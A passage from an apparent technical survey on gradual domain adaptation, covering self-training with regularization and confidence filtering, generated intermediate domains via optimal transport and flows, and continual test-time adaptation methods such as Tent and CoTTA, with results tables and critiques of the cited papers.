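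In ordinary supervised learning, regularization matters less as the sample grows, because more true labels make a bad fit less likely. Kumar and colleagues predicted that this would not happen in gradual self-training. They took a fixed set of digit images, with labels for the upright versions, and rotated it in 3-degree steps up to 60 degrees.

| Images | No adaptation | Gradual, no regularization | Gradual, with regularization |
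|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 93.1 |
| 5,000 | 29.9 | 53.6 | 91.7 |
| 20,000 | 33.9 | 55.1 | 87.4 |

The accuracy gap between the regularized and unregularized models was 37 points with 2,000 images and 32 points with 20,000. It narrowed only because the regularized model got worse; the unregularized one did not improve. These accuracies aren't comparable with the main digit results, because the same images appear here at every angle and the model never has to classify an unfamiliar one.

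### Sharpening and entropy minimization

Entropy minimisation and self-training with hard labels minimise similar quantities. Let $z = w \cdot x + b$ be the score of a two-class linear model and $p = 1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$ its confidence in the label it predicts. The loss against that label is $-\log p$, and the entropy is $-\log p + (1-p)|z|$. Both depend only on $|z|$ and fall as it grows, so both have the form $\phi(|w \cdot x + b|)$ that Kumar and colleagues use to analyse self-training. Lowering either one pushes the boundary away from the data. Without a limit on the weights, scaling up $w$ and $b$ lowers both.

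The two methods differ in which examples have the most influence. The table shows how strongly one small update pushes an example's score, measured by the slope of the loss at the current model. In the "doubled score" column, each label is a compromise between soft and hard, equal to the probability the model would give if its score were twice as large.

| Confidence | Soft label | Doubled score | Hard label | Entropy |
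|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Hard labels push hardest on the examples the model is least sure about. Entropy minimization barely moves these examples and pushes hardest at a confidence of about 82%. Close to the boundary, it acts almost exactly like training on soft labels computed from doubled scores. Far from the boundary, it pushes several times harder than hard labels do, so confident mistakes influence the model more than they do under hard labels.

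When the new model equals the old one, the soft-label loss equals the entropy, but the two methods update the model differently. Soft-label training holds the labels fixed and adjusts only the predictions, which already match the labels, so the model doesn't change. Entropy minimization also lets the labels change, and its whole update comes from that change.

Fixed labels also offer some protection against collapse to a single class. Kumar and colleagues label each domain once, then train on those labels for 10 or 20 passes through the data. If the domain contains both classes, the refit can't achieve a low loss by predicting one class everywhere. Entropy minimization lacks this protection, because a large enough $b$ gives every example the same confident prediction and almost zero entropy. Self-training would lose it too if it assigned new labels after every small update, because it would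 then descend $\phi(|z|)$ directly. This matters for models that keep updating after deployment, some of which collapse in this way.

### Dropping uncertain examples

A regularized refit with hard labels will move the boundary, but it also learns from any labels that are wrong. The simplest way to limit this is the filter used by Kumar and colleagues, which drops the 10% of examples with the lowest confidence, measured as the largest probability the network gives to any class. Without this filter, the accuracy of gradual self-training fell from 87.9% to 80.3% on the rotated digits, and by about two points on the portraits.

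Dropping a fixed share of examples keeps the same proportion in every domain, whereas a fixed confidence cut-off of 95% might keep nearly everything in one domain and almost nothing in the next. *CoVar* (2026) shows that in a related problem, labelling the pixels of images when only some images have labels, raising the cut-off made the remaining pseudo-labels more accurate but sharply reduced their number.

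*Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2026) builds this trade-off into an error bound. It splits the excess error on the target into separate terms for coverage (the error from rejecting examples), wrong labels among the accepted examples, the shift between domains, the sample size and regularization. Dropping a fixed percentage of examples, least confident first, sets the coverage directly and, if confidence is informative, also lowers the error among the accepted labels. For example, suppose a model mislabels 300 of 2,000 images, and 100 of these mistakes are among the 200 least confident images. Dropping those 200 cuts the share of wrong labels from 15% to 11%, but the model is then refitted without a tenth of the data.

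Under conditions that Heidarizadeh and colleagues call mild, the coverage and label-error terms grow only logarithmically along the path, which would be much slower than the growth in the 2020 and 2022 bounds. But controlling the label error requires assumptions about confidence, for instance that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of its predictions with 90% confidence are correct.

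The exact confidence threshold may matter little. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) describes a method that adapts a model from photographs to clip art, using the model's confident predictions to build a prototype of each class. Removing the threshold lowered mean average precision by 1.9 points, but thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave results within 0.13 points of one another. More elaborate rules are not necessarily better. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) reports no benefit in pixel labelling from giving each class its own threshold, chosen to balance label noise against coverage.

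### When confidence misleads

An obvious objection to filtering is that confidence is least reliable when the shift is large. Joo and Klabjan (2024) attribute the poor results of self-training under distribution shift to a widening gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence measures how far an example is from the old boundary, which is a poor guide to correctness once a whole class has crossed it. In the two-point example, the target's positive point scores −1/3 after two steps of drift. After two more steps of the same size, an unadapted model would score it −5/3 and so be more confident in the wrong label, which no confidence-based filter can fix.

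The digit results fit the objection. Direct self-training, which adapts to the whole rotation at once, reached 33.0% accuracy with the filter and 31.1% without it. The unadapted models in the two runs differed by about as much, even though the filter doesn't affect them. The filter clearly helped gradual self-training, because after a small step the model is still right about most examples and its low-confidence predictions are more likely to be the wrong ones. Filtering therefore makes small steps work better but can't replace them.

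Even when steps are short, filtering can discard the examples that show where the data are going. Suppose only a tenth of each class in the two-point example drifts. The other positives stay at (1, 1), while the drifting ones move to (1, 1/3), (1, −1/3) and finally (1, −1), and the negatives mirror them. After the first step, the old classifier (0, 1) gives the drifting examples a confidence of only 1/3, so a filter that drops the least confident 10% removes them all. The remaining data have not moved, so nothing forces the refit to change. The same happens after the second step, when the drifting examples already have the wrong pseudo-labels. After the third, they are all still mislabeled, but their confidence matches that of the other examples, so the filter can no longer identify them. Without the filter, the first refit has to move to restore the margin, and gradual self-training labels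 every example correctly throughout.

A filter is most useful when a class moves as a whole, and risky when a small part of the class moves ahead of the rest. The coverage term in the bound of Heidarizadeh and colleagues penalizes rejection, but an operator still has to check which examples the filter rejects. If they come mostly from one class, one sensor or the most recent week, the filter may be hiding the drift.

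Joo and Klabjan propose smoothing the pseudo-labels by averaging the model's predictions during training and applying a relative rather than a fixed threshold. The method still depends on the model being right often enough at the start.

### Weighting the old domain against the new

Another way to limit the damage from wrong labels is to keep some of the previous domain in the training data. The dynamic weighting method of Wang, Cao and colleagues does this in four steps:

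1. Split two neighbouring domains into small batches and pair a batch from the old domain with one from the new.
2. Label the examples in both batches with the current model.
3. Update the model on $(1 - \varrho)$ times the loss on the old batch plus $\varrho$ times the loss on the new one.
4. Raise $\varrho$ from 0 to 1 in equal increments, then move on to the next pair of domains.

The model relabels each batch, so later batches benefit from earlier corrections, but the labels are no longer fixed during the refit. Wang, Cao and colleagues compared their schedule with three others, using only the source and target domains and either zero or four intermediate values of $\varrho$.

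| Schedule for $\varrho$ | Digits, none | Digits, four | Portraits, none | Portraits, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal increments | 83.3 | 88.1 | 82.9 | 85.3 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| Random | 83.4 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| Random, sorted upwards | 84.1 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 84.5 |

The steady schedule gains four points over a fixed weight on the digits and 0.6 points on the portraits. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 83.6% instead of 88.1% for what appears to be the same digit test. Most of the method's advantage seems to come from something other than the schedule, because even with no intermediate values the method scores far above direct self-training on digits rotated to the same angle.

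In theory, the schedule should have limited benefits. When $\varrho$ is 0.5, the model trains on an equal mixture of old and new examples. This resembles the 2020 experiment that slowly replaced upright digits with tilted ones and brought no improvement. Reweighting the examples adds no images at the angles in between, so if the current model mislabels most of the new domain, introducing that domain more slowly will not correct the labels.

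With intermediate domains, the dynamic weighting method's best reported accuracies are 97.6% on the digits and 87.1% on the portraits. The paper's text reports leads of 11.2 points on the digits and 4.3 on the forest data, but its table gives 10.1 and 0.7. On photographs with gradually worsening corruption, the method's error was 15.5%, compared with 28.1% for gradual self-training and 15.6% for the best rival, a test-time adaptation method. The method is therefore competitive, but these experiments don't establish that the weighting is the reason.

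### Adversarial self-training

Shi and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, change the inputs but not the pseudo-labels. The current model labels the new domain as usual. During training, the procedure searches around each input for the small change that most increases the loss, and trains the model to give the changed input the same pseudo-label. The changes are at most 0.1 for the digits and 0.031 for the portraits. Shi and Liu originally wanted models that resist deliberate tampering, so they measured accuracy on both untouched images ("clean") and images altered by an attacker ("adversarial").

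| Training | Digits, clean | Digits, adversarial | Portraits, clean | Portraits, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradual self-training | 90.1 | 6.0 | 82.0 | 40.2 |
| Adversarial in every domain | 90.6 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial from the best starting domain, 5% dropped | 97.2 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 77.3 |

The first two rows show results from dropping the usual 10% of examples. Standard self-training got worse when Shi and Liu dropped fewer, but the adversarial version improved, so wrong labels seem to harm it less. The digits result in the bottom row is close to the 98.4% that standard training reached with true labels for every intermediate image.

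That row overstates what an operator could achieve, because Shi and Liu used labelled validation data from the target to choose when to begin adversarial training. The best start was the ninth domain for the digits and the first for the portraits. Without that choice, the gain in clean accuracy is only 0.5 points on the digits and 2.7 on the portraits. The gain in adversarial accuracy is large either way.

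A simplified case shows why clean accuracy can rise. Two equally common classes are spread around $-\mu$ and $\mu$ on a line, so the best threshold is 0, but the old model's threshold is at $w$. A refit that only minimises the error rate on the pseudo-labels leaves the threshold at $w$. If the inputs can move by up to $\epsilon$, every example within $\epsilon$ of the new threshold also counts as an error. The refit therefore shifts the threshold towards the sparse region between the classes, by $\epsilon$ or until it reaches 0. With $w = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold moves to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0 over three rounds.

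Adversarial training penalizes boundaries that pass close to the data, as the ramp loss does when the weights are limited. The theorem compares adversarial training to a refit that has no margin, so it does not show an advantage over a well-regularized refit. The experiments are better evidence of that advantage, since the standard method in the table already used dropout, batch normalization and a penalty on large weights.

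Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and Shi and Liu found that it did so in the first two domains, where almost all the pseudo-labels were correct. It helped later, when more of them were wrong. Results from single-step adaptation are consistent with this. In *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), adding altered versions of the source images, whose labels are correct, lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 to 11.7 points and raised robustness by only 2.2 to 2.9 points. *SRoUDA* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) instead trained adversarially on pseudo-labelled target images, with an extra step to limit the spread of wrong labels, and reported no loss of clean accuracy. An operator who expects nearly perfect pseudo-labels at first would therefore do better to start with standard self-training and switch later, but has no reliable way to tell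 when without target labels.

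## Choosing, ordering and constructing the intermediate domains

Gradual self-training needs a sequence of unlabelled domains, and the experiments so far have all had one. The yearbook portraits have dates, and researchers chose the angles of the rotated digits. In practice, the unlabelled data may come as a single unordered set, cover only a few points between source and target, or include nothing between them. A method has to rely more on guesswork when there is less real intermediate data.

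### Recovering a lost order

Chen and Chao (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, start from a labelled source, an unlabelled target and one unsorted pool of examples from somewhere in between. Their Intermediate Domain Labeler (IDOL) sorts the pool in two stages. The coarse stage estimates how close each example is to the source or target, using a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs:

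1. Train the discriminator on the source and target data.
2. Score every example still in the pool.
3. Move the examples that look most like the source to the source side, and an equal number that look most like the target to the target side.
4. Retrain the discriminator on the enlarged sides, and repeat until the pool is empty.

The round in which an example leaves the pool and the side it joins determine its place in the sequence. With 14,000 portraits and seven rounds, each side would gain 1,000 portraits per round. Retraining the discriminator matters because one trained only on the two ends gives unreliable scores to examples far from both. Chen and Chao also tried ranking examples by the classifier's confidence, but this tended to select easy examples that did not necessarily follow the shift.

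The coarse scores ignore the classes, so IDOL's fine stage checks whether a candidate for the next domain preserves the distinctions between them. It self-trains the current model on the candidate, then self-trains the resulting model back on the current domain. If this round trip reproduces the current model's pseudo-labels, the candidate is a good next step. In practice, IDOL gives each remaining example a weight, initially its coarse score, and adjusts the weights to make the round trip more consistent. The examples with the highest weights become the next domain. The check needs no labels beyond those of the source.

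This check catches a failure in the earlier two-point example, where the positive point starts at (1, 1) and drifts straight down, the negative point mirrors it, and the source classifier is (0, 1). If the candidate is the target, with the positive point at (1, −1/3), self-training gives both points the wrong label and flips the classifier. The flipped classifier then mislabels both source points on the way back, so the round trip fails. If the candidate is the intermediate domain, with the positive point at (1, 1/3), the round trip reproduces both source labels.

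The round-trip check can miss a longer jump. If the positive point is at (1, −1), the old classifier scores it −1, which is wrong but has a full margin. Refitting can then leave the classifier unchanged, in which case it passes the check perfectly. The check therefore depends on the coarse stage to keep such distant examples out of the next domain.

Chen and Chao report that, on rotated digits and portraits, the sequences IDOL found led to accuracy comparable to that from predefined sequences, and that refining a predefined sequence with IDOL improved accuracy further. Sorting by date is therefore not necessarily best, even when dates are available. IDOL still needs the user to choose the number of domains, makes them all the same size and assumes fixed class proportions. A user may also want to leave some domains out. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) describes TTL, which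 selects intermediate domains by their difficulty and their closeness to one another.

Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, suggest that intermediate examples may not need to be sorted by how far they have shifted. Earlier theory assumed that the learner has intermediate data and knows how far each example has shifted. Abnar and colleagues hypothesize that the data are enough, because repeated self-training on the whole pool forms an implicit curriculum. At first the model labels the least shifted examples correctly. Training on those labels moves the decision boundary, so the next round gets slightly more shifted examples right.

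The 2020 experiments by Kumar and colleagues only partly support this. Pooled self-training came within about six points of gradual self-training on the Gaussian data, but on the rotated digits it scored 38.0% against 87.9%. An implicit order can emerge only if wrong labels from the far end of the pool do not overwhelm the correct ones from the near end.

Huang and colleagues tested order more directly by running their own method, FlowGDA, on the usual sequence of domains and on the same domains in other orders. The last row gives their separate result with no intermediate domains.

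| Order of the domains | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| Neighbours swapped | 95.6 | 98.0 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| Random | 92.8 | 94.7 | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| Reversed | 90.7 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 69.2 |
| No intermediate domains | 92.6 | 94.7 | 80.9 | 71.6 |

In Huang and colleagues' experiments with FlowGDA, intermediate domains in random order gave almost no benefit, and in reverse order they hurt performance. Swapping neighbouring domains lowered performance by only one or two points, so a sorting method probably only needs to be roughly right. The paper gives no error bars, and FlowGDA is not plain self-training, so the sizes of these losses may not carry over to plain self-training.

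### Filling gaps along a geodesic

If the order is known but the domains are too far apart, one option is to generate more. He and colleagues use their error bound to derive where to place them. The bound grows with path length, so the new domains should lie along the shortest path between the two distributions, called a geodesic.

Suppose half the source examples are negatives at 0 and half are positives at 1, while the unlabelled target examples are at 4 and 5. The optimal transport plan under squared distance sends 0 to 4 and 1 to 5, for an average squared distance of 16. Sending 0 to 5 and 1 to 4 would give an average of 17. Along the geodesic, each example moves in a straight line at constant speed to its matched target. A tenth of the way along, the examples are at 0.4 and 1.4, and halfway they are at 2 and 3.

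The source classifier's threshold is 0.5, so it labels the whole target positive. But splitting the shift into ten steps of 0.4 makes each step shorter than the margin of 0.5. If self-training moves the threshold back to the middle of the gap after every step, the threshold ends at 4.5 and every label is correct, even though nobody collected any data between 1 and 4.

The two plans move the examples the same total distance, but crossing over would make the classes overlap halfway. A path that gradually replaces source examples with target examples is also as short as any other in $W_1$, yet it failed in the 2020 digit experiment. In $W_2$, replacing a single tight cluster a twentieth at a time gives a path about 4.5 times as long as moving the cluster steadily. Following the shortest path is therefore useful advice only when $p$ is above 1.

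The method of He and colleagues is called GOAT, for Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport. It has four steps:

1. Pass the source and target examples through the first layers of the source-trained network, to get an internal representation $z$ of each.
2. Find the cheapest transport plan $\gamma$ between the two sets of representations.
3. For each source example $i$ and target example $j$ that the plan pairs, and each $t$ from 1 to $T$, create the point $\frac{T-t}{T} z_i + \frac{t}{T} z_j$ with weight $\gamma_{ij}$.
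4. Self-train the remaining layers on the generated domains in order.

With real intermediate domains, GOAT applies the same steps between each pair of neighbouring domains. The exact transport plan is small enough to store because it needs at most $m + n - 1$ pairs for $m$ source and $n$ target examples. For 50,000 examples on each side, that is 99,999 pairs out of a possible 2.5 billion. The time needed to find the exact plan grows slightly faster than the cube of the sample size, so for large datasets He and colleagues suggest computing an approximate plan and then discarding tiny weights.

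The representation is necessary because averaging pixels does not reproduce most shifts. Averaging an upright 7 with a tilted 7 gives two faint, overlapping sevens, not one seven at half the angle. He and colleagues found that generating points in pixel space gave lower accuracy than generating them in the network's second convolutional layer. Accuracy rose and then fell as the layer used got deeper.

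The table shows accuracy without generated domains before the arrow and with four generated domains in each gap after it. He and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

| Real intermediate domains | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 → 47.5 | 40.5 → 79.1 | 73.3 → 74.2 | 63.0 → 66.5 |
| 1 | 56.3 → 56.2 | 54.2 → 85.3 | 74.5 → 74.7 | 65.9 → 69.1 |
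| 2 | 61.6 → 70.3 | 67.6 → 90.3 | 77.0 → 77.2 | 66.9 → 69.8 |
| 3 | 66.3 → 74.0 | 73.9 → 90.4 | 80.7 → 81.3 | 66.9 → 68.8 |

The two digit datasets differ because their shifts have different geometry. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, which moves every image by the same vector. When a whole distribution moves this way, the transport plan that minimizes total squared distance pairs each example with its own shifted copy. The generated path can then follow the real one closely, even with no intermediate data.

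Rotation moves each image in a different direction. The target digits are at 45 degrees, so the gap between neighbouring real domains is 45 degrees in the first row, 22.5 in the second and 15 in the third. Generated domains helped only when the gap was 15 degrees, so on this dataset they can add to a fairly dense sequence of real domains but cannot substitute for one.

How much generated domains help depends on which examples are mixed. In an ablation on rotated digits with two real domains, He and colleagues replaced the optimal transport plan with random pairs, with uniform weights, and with an oracle that pairs each image with its own rotated copy. Random pairs and uniform weights gave little or no gain over gradual self-training without generated domains, while the optimal plan did almost as well as the oracle.

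On the portraits, adding four generated domains gained less than one point in every case. The largest gain from any number of generated domains was 2.9 points, with two real domains. The gains on forest cover were more consistent, ranging from about two to three and a half points.

### Building a bridge from the two ends

Abnar and colleagues found that iterative self-training falls short when intermediate data are missing. Their method, GIFT, creates virtual examples by mixing the internal representations of source and target examples. The current model labels the target examples, and GIFT pairs examples that share a predicted label. The mixture starts close to the source and moves towards the target as training proceeds. In controlled tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, GIFT did better than iterative self-training without intermediate data.

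*Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* describes FixBi, which trains one model on mostly source mixtures and another on mostly target mixtures, and each learns from the other's outputs. He et al. tested a related method, CoVi, as an alternative to GOAT. With no real intermediate domains, CoVi scored 48.4% on the rotated digits, slightly below plain self-training.

Flow-based methods replace the straight mixture with a learned movement. A flow moves every point of a distribution continuously through a smooth, invertible map, and a normalizing flow also keeps track of the probability density as it goes. Stopping the flow at several moments gives a series of intermediate domains. In a gradient flow, the direction of movement comes from a measure $D$ of how much the current distribution $\rho$ differs from the target $p_T$. As *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* explains,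 moving in small discrete steps amounts to solving a sequence of optimization problems of the form

$$\rho_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\rho}\; D(\rho, p_T) + \frac{1}{2\eta} W_2^2(\rho, \rho_k).$$

The first term pulls the new domain towards the target, and the second keeps it close to the previous one. A smaller $\eta$ gives shorter steps. For example, if the source is a single point at 0, the target is a point at 4, $D$ is half the squared distance between two points, and $\eta = 1$, then each step covers half the remaining distance, so the domains are at 2, 3, 3.5 and so on. The first step of such a path is the longest, whereas the steps along a constant-speed geodesic are equal.

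FlowGDA, from Huang and colleagues, uses flow matching, which learns how examples move between domains by ordinary regression. It takes an example $z_l$ from one domain and $z_r$ from the next, picks a random point $z_t = (1-t)z_l + t z_r$ between them, and trains a network to predict the velocity $z_r - z_l$. A second network learns the movement from the source to the current domain. Training alternates between these two networks and the encoder that produces the representations. Another loss penalizes the encoder if the original source classifier misclassifies source examples after they have moved. Removing this loss lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points, depending on the dataset.

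The flow may not learn how one domain turns into the next. The velocity network also receives $z_r$ as an input, so it could fit the loss perfectly just by computing the velocity as $(z_r - z_t)/(1-t)$. The gains may therefore come more from the encoder's training and the source labels than from a learned path.

FlowGDA does not solve the problem of missing domains, since Huang and colleagues list ordered intermediate domains among its requirements. They also tested how much a single intermediate domain helps. The source was upright digits, the target was digits rotated by 60 degrees, and the angle of the intermediate domain varied. Over five runs, accuracy was highest when that angle was near 30 degrees, and lower and less stable when it was close to either end. The result was worst with no intermediate domain. The peak near 30 degrees fits the margin argument, because the midpoint makes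 the longest step as short as possible.

Huang and colleagues' accuracy results for different numbers of domains are less consistent. One intermediate domain raised accuracy on rotated digits from 92.6% to 95.1%, but lowered it on forest cover from 71.6% to 69.2%. The 92.6% is surprising because the six methods He and colleagues tested scored between 44.6% and 51.6% with no intermediate data and a rotation of 45 degrees. Huang and colleagues do not explain why their method depends so much less on intermediate domains than the others.

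### When the bridge leads to the wrong class

Generated intermediate domains are built from only the source data and the unlabeled target data, and two different histories of gradual shift can share both but have opposite target labels. Any method that generates these domains therefore relies on a guess about which target cluster evolved from which source cluster. If the guess is wrong, the final labels can be wrong even when every later step works perfectly.

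The two-point example shows exactly when this happens. The positive point drifts down from (1, 1) by a distance $d$, and the negative point mirrors it. The squared distance is $d^2$ for the right pairing and $4 + (2-d)^2$ for the wrong one, so the plan that minimizes squared distance is right only if $d$ is less than 2. GIFT's rule relies on the labels the source classifier (0, 1) gives to the target, which are right only if $d$ is less than 1.

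| Drift $d$ | Target's positive point | Cost, right pairing | Cost, wrong pairing | Cheapest plan | Pairing by predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | (1, 1/3) | 0.44 | 5.78 | right | right |
| 4/3 | (1, −1/3) | 1.78 | 4.44 | right | wrong |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 4 | 4 | tie | wrong |
| 8/3 | (1, −5/3) | 7.11 | 4.44 | wrong | wrong |

In the last row, the geodesic carries the positive source point from (1, 1) through (0, 4/3) to (−1, 5/3), where the negatives are. The classes stay well apart throughout, and each of the four steps has length 0.53, well below the margin. The classifier (0, 1) has zero loss on every generated domain but mislabels the entire target. Gradual self-training on real intermediate data would have labeled the target correctly. An operator could not detect the failure from the training loss or the step size.

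Such cases can arise even when the probability of each label given the features is the same in all domains. He et al. assume a representation with this property and conclude that the distance between joint distributions reduces to the distance between the inputs, but the last row is a counterexample. A point's label is always the sign of its first coordinate, so the assumption holds. Yet the inputs are 2.11 apart in $W_1$, while the joint distributions are 2.67 apart, because the shortest way to move the inputs changes the labels. The assumption constrains the labels only where domains overlap, and here they do not.

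FlowGDA's loss on moved source examples can favour the wrong pairing of source classes with target clusters. If the representation stays fixed, moving the source's positive point to the wrong cluster gives it a score of 5/3 under the original classifier and a cross-entropy loss of 0.17, while moving it to the right cluster gives a score of −5/3 and a loss of 1.84. Updating the encoder could change these figures, but the loss contains no information about which target cluster belongs to which class.

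Real data solve this problem better, and a small amount can be enough. If the operator in the last row has one real unlabelled domain, collected halfway, with the positive point at (1, −1/3), both gaps become 4/3 and the optimal transport plan pairs the points correctly across each. Gradual self-training with only that domain would fail, because 4/3 exceeds the margin of 1, and GOAT without it would generate domains along the wrong path. Using GOAT with the real domain succeeds. This is consistent with the rotated digits, where generated domains became useful only after real ones had narrowed the gaps. A few labelled target examples would also determine the correct pairing.

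### A narrow set of tests

The experiments on generated domains give little evidence of how often wrong pairing happens in practice. Huang and colleagues use the same four datasets as He and colleagues, and Chen and Chao use two of them. Two of the four consist of the same handwritten digits under an artificial shift. In the digit tests of He and colleagues, the target contains the same 50,000 images as the source, rotated or brightened. Every source example therefore has an exact counterpart, and the class proportions are identical. These conditions make correct pairing unusually easy for a transport plan, which must use up all the probability on both sides.

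Comparisons across papers are even weaker. Huang and colleagues use GOAT's best figures from its original tests, where the digits were rotated by 45 degrees. Their figure for gradual self-training, 83.8%, probably comes from the 2020 comparison of refitting rules, where the digits were rotated by 60 degrees. They list Shi and Liu's adversarial method at 90.6% on the digits and claim a 6.4-point lead for FlowGDA, which reached 97.0%. Shi and Liu's best version reached 97.2%, though it used target labels to choose when to begin. FlowGDA's lead over earlier methods is therefore uncertain on the dataset where it looks largest.

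Pretrained features could change the problem more than better intermediate domains. A network pretrained on a large, varied dataset may place source and target examples of the same class close together, which shortens the gap and makes the pairing with the smallest total distance more likely to be correct. Cai and colleagues saw a benefit of this kind when they adapted between different subclasses of the same categories. Intermediate domains then also have less to add. Abnar and colleagues tested GIFT on natural shifts with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that GIFT improved little on iterative self-training.

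GOAT and FlowGDA were developed on small networks (three or four convolutional layers for images), so their results do not show how much a bridge would help a pretrained model. The wrong-pairing problem would remain wherever, in the pretrained representation, a class has moved closer to another class's old position than to its own. An operator can check for this risk by comparing the transport cost of the optimal plan with that of the best plan that pairs the clusters differently. If the two costs are close, as in the third row of the table above, the data do not determine which bridge is right.

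## Adapting to a test stream that never ends

In gradual self-training, the operator knows the order of the domains, can train on each one for as long as necessary, and counts mistakes only on the last. A deployed model has no last domain. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formal version of this problem. A trained classifier receives small batches of unlabelled inputs and must label each batch as it arrives. It can update itself, often with only one gradient step per batch, but it can't revisit earlier batches, look ahead or use the source data. It also gets no signal when conditions change.

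Batches in a stream are much smaller than the domains in earlier sections. Kumar and colleagues pseudo-labelled 2,000 portraits at a time and trained on them for 10 or 20 passes, whereas a stream method may see 64 images once. Classes may also arrive in runs, which repeatedly breaks the assumption of fixed class proportions. A camera above a motorway, for example, might record only cars for an hour. Conditions also return, as daylight does for a car, so a model can no longer safely forget earlier ones. Maharana and colleagues add that forgetting here means losing the general ability of the source model, which is the only ability that anyone checked before deployment.

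Most of the earlier error bounds are uninformative for such a stream, because they grow with every step. If each step is one batch of 64 images and the hidden constant is 1, the sampling term in the linear bound, $T/\sqrt{n}$, grows by 1/8 with each batch and passes 100% after eight batches. The exponential bound becomes useless about as quickly. The linear bound also includes the path length, which increases every day as the light fades and returns, even if noon today looks just like noon last year. The guarantee for an unadapted model depends only on the direct distance between the source and the current domain, which stays bounded, so on a long enough stream the unadapted model always has the better guarantee.

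A few of the earlier results do level off, but only if each refit removes errors faster than the drift creates them, which a single gradient step on 64 images may not do.

### Tent and CoTTA

Tent changes only the batch-normalization layers, which rescale each internal channel by a mean and a standard deviation and then apply a learned scale and a learned shift. Normally the mean and deviation come from the training data. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, describe what Tent does with each batch:

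1. Recompute the means and deviations from the current batch.
2. Predict the labels and calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers this entropy, changing only the scales and shifts.
4. Keep the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

Step 1, recomputing the statistics, can be used on its own and accounts for most of Tent's accuracy gain. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested Step 1 alone and full Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Step 1 raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and full Tent raised it by 13.3. Both methods lowered accuracy in a few mild conditions, such as slightly brightened images, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate.

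Statistics recomputed for each batch don't carry over, so a bad batch cannot affect the next one. Tent keeps its updated scales and shifts, so entropy minimization's tendency towards one confident answer for every input can build up from batch to batch.

CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, updates all the weights and has two safeguards against accumulated error. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that provides the labels. For each batch, it works as follows:

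1. Check how confident the original source model is. If it is confident, the teacher labels the inputs directly. If not, the teacher labels several randomly altered copies of each input and averages its answers.
2. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities.
3. Move the teacher's weights $\theta'$ slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$, using $\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta$.
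4. Pick a small random share of the student's weights and restore them to their source values.

The user sees the teacher's predictions. Because the labels are soft and the teacher and student are identical at the first batch, the student can learn only from the averaging over altered copies at that point. The usual value of $\alpha$ is 0.999, so the teacher lags about a thousand batches behind the student.

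### Gradual and abrupt streams

The margin argument suggests that a stream that changes smoothly should be easier to follow than one that jumps. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested the same methods on both kinds of stream. Their abrupt stream is ImageNet-C, which applies the 15 corruptions to photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They went through the corruptions one after another at the highest severity and repeated the sequence 20 times. Their smooth stream is CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions), a benchmark from Press and colleagues (2023) in which one corruption fades out as the next fades in.

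The table gives average accuracy with 64 images per batch. RDumb regularly resets the model to its source weights. PeTTA pulls the model back towards those weights, more strongly the further it has moved from them.

| Method | Abrupt stream | Smooth stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Tent | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA with a teacher that never moves | 35.4 | 26.3 |
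| PeTTA | 36.9 | 13.4 |
| RDumb | 41.7 | 37.0 |

Smooth change didn't help any of these methods. CoTTA was the best on the abrupt stream and did worse than no adaptation on the smooth one. Recomputing statistics serves as a control because that method has no memory, and its four-point drop suggests that the images in the smooth stream are somewhat harder. RDumb lost about as much, but CoTTA and PeTTA lost far more, probably because they carried errors from batch to batch.

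*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found an effect in the same direction with an abrupt sequence that did not repeat. CoTTA scored 35.5% on that sequence and 9.8% on a smooth stream that was about equally hard for the source model. ROID, which keeps mixing the source weights back into the current ones, scored 48.6% on the abrupt sequence and 40.5% on the smooth one.

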